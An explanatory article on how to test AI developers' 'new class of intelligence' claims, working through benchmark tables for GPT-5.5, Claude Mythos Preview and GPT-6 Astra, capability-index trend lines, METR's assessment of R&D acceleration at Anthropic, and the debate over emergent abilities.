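# Claims that an AI model is a new class of intelligence, and how to test them

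## What the claims say, and the terms needed to test them

Companies that build large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and operate other software) release new versions every few months, and they nearly always say the new one is better. In 2026 some also made new-class claims, statements that a model differs in kind from earlier models, not only in how well it scores. Such a claim may be true, and it matters if it is, because a developer may hold a model back or a customer may hand over work on the strength of it. But the people who make these claims rarely offer a test for them and often mean different things.

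On 23 April 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5.5 under the line "A new class of intelligence for real work". The line stands at the top of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Further down, the company printed 37 rows of test scores for the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.4. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models fix real problems from software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, the score rose from 57.7% to 58.6%, a gain of 0.9 points. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, it rose from 27.1% to 35.4%, a gain of 8.3. About two thirds of the rows lie between those two gains. The rest lie outside them, some a long way outside, as this selection shows. (A token is the fragment of a word that a model reads as one unit.)

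| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2, 64,000–128,000 tokens | Find the right one of eight similar items in a long text | 86.0% | 83.1% | −2.9 |
| MMMU Pro, no tools | Answer questions about images | 81.2% | 81.2% | 0.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert-level academic questions | 52.1% | 52.2% | +0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix problems in real software projects | 57.7% | 58.6% | +0.9 |
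| GDPval | Produce professional work in 44 occupations | 83.0% | 84.9% | +1.9 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a computer | 75.0% | 78.7% | +3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Carry out jobs at a command line | 75.1% | 82.7% | +7.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 27.1% | 35.4% | +8.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract visual puzzles | 73.3% | 85.0% | +11.7 |
| MRCR v2, 512,000–1 million tokens | The same search in a far longer text | 36.6% | 74.0% | +37.4 |

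GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 in 33 of the 37 rows, the same in one, and lower in three. The median change is 3.7 points. Six rows show a gain of more than ten points, and five of those involve inputs of roughly 256,000 tokens or more. If anything in OpenAI's results looks like a change of kind, it is the ability to keep track of a text as long as several books. The short table near the top of OpenAI's page includes none of those five rows.

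Percentage points are also a rough measure of improvement. The two FrontierMath percentages are consistent with 13 and 17 solved problems out of 48, in which case the largest gain in the short table would be four problems. On Tau2-bench Telecom, which simulates customer service for a phone company, the model scored 98.0%, up 5.2 points from its predecessor's 92.8%. The failure rate fell from 7.2% to 2.0%, so the improvement looks larger when measured by failures than by successes.

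OpenAI described GPT-5.5 in different ways. In discussing cybersecurity, the company called it an "incremental but important step". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, told reporters "This is a new class of intelligence", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*. He also told journalists that the model "is one step, and we expect to see many", according to AFP's *OpenAI says new model adept at making AI better* (2026), and said that with so many releases it would probably be hard to distinguish one from another. These remarks are consistent only if "class" is used loosely, because steps that people struggle to tell apart are not classes in any strict sense.

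### The claims for Mythos and Astra

Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the developer of the Claude models, had made its own claim two weeks earlier. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document reporting the model's tests and risks, described "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks" over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous frontier model. This claim is narrower than OpenAI's slogan because it concerns scores and names the model to compare. Anthropic also acted on it by keeping Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and giving a limited set of partners access for defensive work.

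R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) compared Mythos with the best competitor that Anthropic had listed for each test. Mythos led on 17 of the 18 tests, and its median lead on those 17 was 13.1 points. All the figures came from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company had verified them. They measure Mythos's lead over other companies' models, while the related question in the system card is how far Mythos is from Opus 4.6.

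The boldest wording came on 3 September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. The headline of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* was "A new generation of intelligence". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman spoke of a "generational leap" at the press briefing and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system as able as a human across most kinds of work. Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached it, and left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

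He gave no definition that would help them decide. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reproduces an account of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. Days before, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called AGI a poorly defined term and "an irrelevant marketing term", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, reports that Altman had already said in August 2025 that the term was not useful, some months after suggesting that AGI was close. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, outside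 evaluators also disputed Brockman's claim, arguing that high scores owed much to optimised prompts.

The strength of a slogan is a poor guide to how much a model has improved. Astra's successor arrived in November under a more modest slogan, "A new standard for professional work", which heads OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's overall index, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI reported gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, and 9 points on a test of scientific work at the command line, each for less than a third of the cost. These gains would be among the larger ones in the GPT-5.5 table, though the comparison is rough because that table uses different tests.

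### Six things a speaker can mean

Behind phrases such as "new class", "leap" and "generation" there are at least six separate claims.

- The model is above trend, meaning that it scores higher than a line fitted to earlier models predicts for its release date. Anthropic said this of Mythos Preview, whose gains it placed above the trend it had seen before.
- The model can do something that no earlier model could. Brockman spoke of models "solving unsolved 100-year-old math problems", a remark that Singh, in *OpenAI launches 'most intelligent' model, says it beat Anthropic*, takes from the Guardian.
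- The model has a different mix of abilities, so that its profile sets it apart and not its overall level. OpenAI said that the gains of GPT-5.5 were especially strong in coding, computer use, office work and early scientific research, and the jump on very long inputs is a better example still.
- The model has passed a line that someone drew in advance. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels named High and Critical for dangerous abilities; the company treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and Astra as its first Critical model.
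- The model can work with less guidance. For Brockman this was what made GPT-5.5 "really special", in the words that AFP quotes.
- The model grasps better what its user intends. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 "understands what you're trying to do faster", with little beside the claim except testers' praise and the customer-service score, and it later made a similar claim for Astra.

Any one of these can hold without the others. A model can land on the trend line and still be the first to complete a particular task, because steady improvement will eventually make some model able to do it. A model can also beat the trend without doing anything new, by succeeding more reliably at tasks its predecessors managed only occasionally. A line drawn in advance can be set at any level, so an ordinary improvement will cross it if a company sets it just above the last model.

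Working with less guidance and grasping intent are the easiest abilities to confuse, and OpenAI's description of GPT-5.5 doesn't separate them. The company told users they could give the model a messy task with several parts and trust it to plan the work, get through the ambiguity and keep going. If someone asks for a sales spreadsheet to be tidied up, one model might work for three hours without asking a question but misread the request and rearrange columns that a colleague's formulas depend on. Another might correctly infer from the file that the user only wants the duplicate rows removed, but need a lot of guidance because it asks permission before each deletion. A test that counts only finished tasks or hours of unattended work would miss this difference.

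### Size, architecture and price

Some launch statements sound like new-class claims but concern how a company built a model or how it sells it. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI built the model. A base model is the network produced by the first and longest stage of training, before the developer tunes it to follow instructions, so the title implies that the releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 reused older networks. Fried reports that for Astra, OpenAI cited its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 processors (GPUs).

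A new base model or a larger training run is a reason to expect higher scores, but it does not show that a model's abilities have improved. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.5 from scratch, and the SWE-Bench Pro score changed by less than a point.

Product tiers are even weaker evidence. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 as Astra, for the hardest projects, and as Sol, for everyday work. Mynavi News lists prices of $40 per million output tokens for Astra and $10 for Sol. Yet Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as GPT-6 Astra, which was OpenAI's top model two months earlier. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of modifying existing code, Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task. "Astra" is the name of a price tier, and the ability of the model sold in that tier changes from one release to the next.

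The fall in cost is real progress. Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task in its index at $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra and $1.01 for GPT-6.2 Sol, and a drop that large may change what people do with a model more than a few extra points on a test would. But checking a claim about cost doesn't require deciding whether the model is a new class of intelligence.

### The terms of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, consists of tasks done at a computer's command line, and GPT-5.5 completed 82.7% of them.

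A benchmark score records performance, which is what a model did on one occasion under one set of conditions. Capability is what the model can do under suitable conditions, and it may be higher. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, according to OpenAI figures reported in Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. The higher figure is more useful for judging what a determined attacker could get out of the model, while the lower one is more relevant to a customer who will take the first answer.

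The harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test. According to Business Standard, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same set of puzzle games, with no change to the model. Harnesses also complicate claims of discovery. An internal version of GPT-5.5, in a harness made for the purpose, helped to find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before some kind of order has to appear in it. The proof appears sound, since it passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments line by line. It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the model rather than the harness, because OpenAI gave no result for GPT-5.4 in the same harness.

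Elicitation is the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out the best a model can do. OpenAI ran the GPT models in its April table in a research environment at "xhigh", a setting that lets a model reason at great length before it answers. It warned that ChatGPT might give slightly different output. Unequal elicitation can create or hide a gap between two models. On Tau2-bench Telecom, OpenAI used the original prompts for both of its own models and left out other companies' results because those companies had adjusted the prompts. This makes the comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 cleaner, but leaves no comparison with other companies' models.

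A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. OpenAI's table gives scores for five of its six models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and all five are between 92.8% and 94.4%. The test can therefore hardly show whether a new model knows much more science. Developers sometimes announce saturation as an achievement. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4, with 98% on a revised version of the problems. That is an achievement, but it also means the test can show almost nothing about whether the next model is better.

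### What a definition has to supply

Testing a new-class claim requires an operational definition, meaning one that specifies how to check whether the claim is true. It must include a measurement, a comparison and a result that would refute the claim. The comparison may be with one other model, a whole series of earlier models or a written threshold, depending on what "new class" means.

| Claim | Measurement | Comparison | Result that would refute it |
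|---|---|---|---|
| Above trend | A score on a scale that covers many models | A line fitted to earlier models | The score lies within the usual scatter around the line |
| A new ability | Success on named tasks | An earlier model with the same harness and number of attempts | The earlier model succeeds too |
| A different mix | Scores on many unlike tests | Models of about the same overall level | The profile has the same shape as theirs |
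| Past a set line | Whatever the line specifies | The line, as written before the test | The model falls short of it |
| Less guidance | How far the model gets before someone has to step in | An earlier model on the same tasks | People step in just as early |
| Better grasp of intent | Choices on requests that leave something open | An earlier model with the same requests | It picks the wanted reading no more often |

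OpenAI's April claim comes with many measurements and a comparison model, GPT-5.4, but OpenAI didn't specify what result would refute it. If "new class" meant better than GPT-5.4 on every test, the three declines would already refute the claim. If it meant better on most tests, nearly any model a company chose to release would qualify, and the phrase would add nothing to "new model". If it meant above trend, a table with one predecessor couldn't test the claim, because establishing a trend requires at least two earlier models.

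GPT-5.5 can fairly be compared with Claude Opus 4.7 as well as with GPT-5.4. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 a week before GPT-5.5, and OpenAI included it in the table. GPT-5.5 beat it by 13.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but lost to it by 5.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro and by 5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The claim that GPT-5.5 was a new class for the field has much less support than the claim that it was a new class for OpenAI.

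The AGI claim is harder to test. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition makes humans the comparison, but it doesn't specify which work counts, how to weigh different occupations, or how often a system has to outperform humans. Brockman did not rely on this definition. He said that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model, and no one can test in September 2026 what people will say later.

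Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview shows that a company can do better, by testing a claim that could fail and reporting that it failed. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated AI research, which a model crosses if it compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend, attributed them to causes other than AI doing the research, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It reported this for the same model whose scores it called a striking leap. The conclusion required judgement, and Anthropic wrote that it held it with less confidence than for any earlier model.

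## Is the model above the trend?

Judging whether a model is above trend requires a scale that covers models from several years, and a single benchmark rarely provides one. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. Recent models all score near the maximum on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Scores on either test stay flat for a long time, rise quickly while the test is at about the right difficulty, and then flatten again. A model released during the rise looks above trend even if it isn't.

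The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get around this. It gives each model a single score, estimated from many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, publishes the index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind.

### How the index works

Suppose two students have taken different exams. Their marks can't settle which student is better, because one exam may have been easier. But if enough other students took both exams, their marks show how the difficulty of the two compares, and the first two students become comparable as well. Ho and colleagues applied this idea to models and benchmarks. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

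$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model should score 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 95% if it is three. The slope is steeper when the tasks are all about equally hard, because scores then go from poor to excellent over a small range of capability.

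The curve also lets us compare gains that start from different scores in OpenAI's April results. If both tests have a slope of 1, GPT-5.5's rise from 92.8% to 98.0% on the telecom test corresponds to 1.34 units of capability, and its rise from 27.1% to 35.4% on FrontierMath Tier 4 corresponds to 0.39. The two tests probably have different slopes, so these figures don't measure how much the model improved, but they show that a smaller gain in percentage points can be a larger gain in capability.

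The capabilities, difficulties and slopes can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them all together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A program searched for the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to help place the benchmarks on a common scale. They found that the estimated capability of the best models rises roughly in a straight line over time. The method does not assume this trend, because the formula does not use release dates.

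The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so both are set by convention, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Doubling all of them and halving every slope also changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch uses different units for its public index, where the leading models of 2026 score above 150.

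The formula fits well on benchmarks with plenty of data. For those with more than 40 scores, it explains about 81% of the variation on average. But it makes some systematic errors, such as underpredicting Claude models' scores on a coding test. Whether one number is enough to describe a model is a separate question. For a trend test, the choice of benchmarks matters more. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves and enters both, its tasks count double without adding information about the models. Two indexes made by the same method from different benchmarks can therefore give different trends.

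### GPT-5.5 against the line

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. In Epoch's table, GPT-5.4 scores 156.2 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.6, a gain of 2.4 points. By Epoch's estimates, the best score in the field has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, the expected gain over the 49 days between the two releases is about 2 points.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Actual gain | Expected gain | Days ahead of the expected pace |
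|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 156.2 | 158.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 to 2.0 | 9 to 14 |
| Pro | 157.9 | 161.3 | 3.4 | 1.9 to 2.0 | 34 to 40 |

The standard model is on trend for practical purposes. If OpenAI had released it two weeks later with the same score, the gain would have been no larger than expected. The gain between the Pro versions, which use more computation on each question, was about 1.4 points larger than expected. That difference may be real, if GPT-5.5 makes better use of extra computation than GPT-5.4 did, but it would still put GPT-5.5 Pro only five or six weeks ahead of the trend.

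Even this lead is uncertain, because the gain includes the errors in both models' scores. If each score could easily be off by one point, and the errors were independent, the gain could easily be off by about 1.4 points. That is as much as the whole excess for the Pro versions and about three times the excess for the standard ones. The error in the gain is somewhat smaller than this, because the two models took many of the same tests, and a wrongly estimated difficulty would shift both scores in the same direction. But the gain also depends on the one predecessor it is measured from, so if GPT-5.4 was a little below the trend line, part of GPT-5.5's gain is only a return to it.

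The result also depends on which trend line one uses. Ho and colleagues tested their own data for a change of pace and found that the yearly gain rose from 0.352 to 0.689 of their units in April 2024, a factor of 1.95. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

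The older trend line rises at roughly half the recent pace, so it would predict a gain of only about 1 point in 49 days. GPT-5.5 would look well above that line, as would almost any model that kept up with the field after 2024, so the older line can't single out one of them. On the current line, the index gives no reason to call the standard GPT-5.5 a new class. OpenAI had not said it was above trend, so this refutes only one possible reading of the slogan.

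### Mythos Preview and the bend in Anthropic's line

Anthropic made the claim about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. It keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which uses internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its values are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The Mythos Preview system card plots the AECI of Anthropic's models against time and reports that the line had become steeper.

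To measure the bend, Anthropic chose a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of about 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, one model later, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3.

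The two answers differ so much because the later line is based on very few models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview two months later. Over so short a period, a one-point error in Mythos's score changes the slope by about 6 points a year. Moving the break back to Opus 4.5 more than doubles the period and makes the slope less sensitive to one score, but it still depends on very few models. The higher ratio describes the gap between two neighbouring models, so it doesn't establish a lasting rate of progress.

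A new top model's capability is also the hardest to estimate. Most benchmarks are too easy for it, and near the top of the logistic curve, a large difference in capability changes the score by only a point or two. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the hardest benchmarks, which are few and usually new. Their difficulty is uncertain too, because hardly any model has done well on them. Ho and colleagues found much wider errors for such benchmarks and thought the method probably overestimates their difficulty. If so, it also overestimates the capability of models that do well on them.

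Ho and colleagues also measured how often a search for a bend finds one that isn't there. They generated artificial scores in which progress never sped up, and their detection procedure gave a false alarm in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on how noisy the scores were and how long a period they covered. When the artificial data included a real doubling of pace, the procedure usually detected it within two or three months if the noise was moderate. The 38% doesn't apply to Anthropic's procedure, which was different. But both procedures compare slopes around a breakpoint with little data on the recent side, so a bend found by either one needs support from later models.

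Anthropic gave a better test nine days after announcing Mythos, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. It fitted a line with no breakpoint to the scores of eight frontier models, up to and including Opus 4.6, and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which Anthropic considered within the error of the earlier trend.

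This is close to a good test of an above-trend claim, because the trend line doesn't depend on the new model's results. Mythos passes it, since a gap of 5.8 points is hard to attribute to scatter when the company treats 1.0 as ordinary.

Opus 4.7's return to the old trend line doesn't establish that Mythos was a fluke. Opus 4.7 was a less capable model, and it came out only nine days after Mythos, so it could hardly have benefited from anything Anthropic had learned by using Mythos. Mythos may also have been larger than the Opus models, and Opus 4.7 would not have shared that increase in size. The result is therefore consistent with either a single step up or the start of a faster trend. It does show that not everything Anthropic made in April 2026 was far above the old line.

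Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubted that the jump was as large as it appeared. He used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's figures to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result. His objection has some merit, since Anthropic picks the tests in the AECI and may also train its models harder for the abilities those tests measure. But his conversion may contain mistakes, because his value for at least one older model, Claude 3 Opus, doesn't match the public one. The bend also doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that now includes comments from November 2026, points out that Anthropic's models also changed pace in late 2025 on the ordinary ECI.

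Naam (2026) argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test scores exaggerate what models can do in practice, because benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. This is probably true, but if an index exaggerated by the same amount every year, its slope would be unaffected. The objection counts against a trend only if the exaggeration grows, and Naam argues that it does. He cites figures from inside OpenAI which show that the length of task its models could finish reliably in real research grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. Naam says he uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published anything as detailed, so it has yet to be shown that Mythos's lead shrinks in real work.

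### One step or a faster trend

Mythos's score could not show whether the model was a single step or part of a faster trend. Anthropic's old line rises 13.6 points a year. If Mythos was a single step, Anthropic's best models should afterwards stay about 5.8 points above that line. If the pace instead rose to 1.9 times its old value in October 2025, the gap would widen by 0.9 × 13.6 points a year, or about 12. It would have reached about 6 points by April 2026, almost exactly the gap for Mythos. The two possibilities would differ clearly only later. By October 2026, the best model would be about 6 points above the old line after a single step, or about 12 above it on the faster trend.

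Most of the models needed to tell the difference were not public. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had access to benchmark scores for some of these models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models by METR's codenames. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October.

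METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The estimate is close to the lower of the two ratios that Anthropic reported in April. It does not support the higher ratio, 4.3, which is above the confidence interval.

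METR explained that its estimate of the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Those models are also evidence against a single step. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous comment on METR's graph, redraws it with several selections of models and concludes that a jump at Mythos followed by the old slope doesn't fit, while a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. This is an informal reanalysis of a few points, and dprkay had to guess which family Model 4 belongs to. Still, it suggests that the choice between "step" and "trend" is too simple, since both may have happened.

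dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates on the graph as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the new pace of about 29 points a year, that is three weeks of progress. So it isn't that Anthropic had far stronger models hidden away all along. The unreleased models matter mainly because they extend the line beyond Mythos, and a slope depends heavily on the points at its end.

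METR's confidence interval excludes a ratio of 1, which is good evidence that the slope of the AECI changed, but it doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the AECI measures the right thing. METR's own judgement was that Anthropic's improvement of its models on well-specified tasks had sped up by a factor of about 2, though it said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. The index may overstate the acceleration because it concentrates on work that is easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. METR also gave reasons why the index might understate the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

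Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was ambiguous even to those who saw it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

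That motive is reasonable, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. There is some reason to trust it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies do give it access to their models. METR was also willing to disagree with Anthropic, its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

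### Why the line became steeper

The test doesn't require an explanation of why a model is above trend, but the reason affects what to expect from the next model. If the company is using its models to build better ones, the trend line may keep getting steeper. If it has caught up on a technique its rivals already had, progress may settle at the new pace.

METR favours the first explanation for the present pace. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computation used to train a model) was not the cause. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though the number is very uncertain. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use the models mostly as assistants, and that fully autonomous work contributes less.

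In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates how much the models would have to help. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and has not seen the unredacted report. Her calculation assumes that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute is still growing at the same rate, better methods must supply all of the extra speed. If compute and methods each used to supply half of the progress, the contribution from methods must triple to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

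Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and they can't get more of it by working faster. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally, so labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times. Easy ideas run out sooner when work goes faster, so she raises the estimate to about ten times.

Cotra's result is close to what Anthropic's staff said in informal votes on their own speed-up, but METR considered the votes very weak evidence. Small changes to Cotra's assumptions would also change her result a lot, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. Her calculation is more useful for showing how much help from AI one has to believe in to accept METR's explanation in full.

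nostalgebraist prefers the other explanation. Epoch's index shows the frontier speeding up about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Broken down by company, almost all of that came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had sped up a field that had already sped up once, one might expect about four times the original pace. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, at a different time. nostalgebraist asks why the second change should not be the same advance in training, large-scale practice at reasoning, reaching Anthropic later.

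This fits METR's concessions that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually low and that causes other than AI were important at the start. METR's case that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers can't use it to decide between a one-time gain from better training and a feedback loop between models and research. Models from 2027 may help. After a one-time gain, the trend should continue in a straight line at the new pace, whereas a feedback loop should make it steepen again unless diminishing returns offset the effect.

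If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's models are well above the company's own past trend, but its line is steeper partly because it was catching up with a pace that OpenAI had already reached. A company that announces an above-trend model should therefore say whether it means its own trend or the whole field's.

### Five months early

The 5.8-point gap for Mythos Preview is real, but it is a difference in degree. It shows that the model reached its level of ability early, not that the level itself is special. At the old pace, an Anthropic model would have reached the same score five months later, in about September 2026. If that lead made Mythos a new class, the later model would belong to the class too, even though it would be exactly on trend.

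A more accurate index would not change this. The logistic formula converts every result, including the first success on a problem that no model had solved, into a position on the same line. The zero and units of that line are conventions, so no value on it marks a border between kinds of model. Such a border may still exist, but it would have to be found by observing the models themselves, just as people learned the freezing point of water by watching water freeze and not from the markings on a thermometer.

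## Does a sudden gain come from the model or from the scoring?

If models fall into distinct kinds, one sign would be an ability that every smaller model lacks and a larger one suddenly has. In 2022 researchers thought they had found dozens of these. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

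Their evidence came from scores on earlier tests, which they plotted against the computation used in training. On one arithmetic test, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected a flaw in its design, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any major change to that design.

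However, even the original evidence doesn't show abilities appearing at a fixed model size. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models at least twice as large did not, perhaps because it had better training data.

Wei and colleagues also noted that the scoring could hide gradual improvement, because a test that accepts only the exact answer gives no credit for a nearly correct one. On six tasks they also measured the loss, which falls as a model gives the right answer a higher probability. The loss was already falling in small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought the scoring explained only part of the pattern, because sudden gains also appeared on tasks where the answer is a single choice.

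### The argument from scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a testable argument in 2023. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability $p$ of getting each token right should rise smoothly. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and the model's chance of getting one right doesn't depend on the others. Then

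$$\text{chance of a perfect answer} \approx p^L, \qquad \text{expected number of errors} \approx L(1-p)$$

A score that counts only perfect answers follows the first formula, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. A score that counts errors follows the second, which is a straight line in $p$. The same arithmetic applies to a job with several steps, and this table shows the results for a 20-step job.

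| Accuracy per step | Expected errors in 20 steps | Chance that all 20 are right | Length of task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 2 | 12% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 1 | 36% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 0.4 | 67% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 98% | 693 steps |

On a 20-step task, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% increases the chance of completing every step correctly from 12% to 82%, although the average number of correct steps only goes from 18 to 19.8. On a 32-step task, the length of a simulated network attack used to test hacking skill, the chance of completing every step correctly would go from 3% to 72%.

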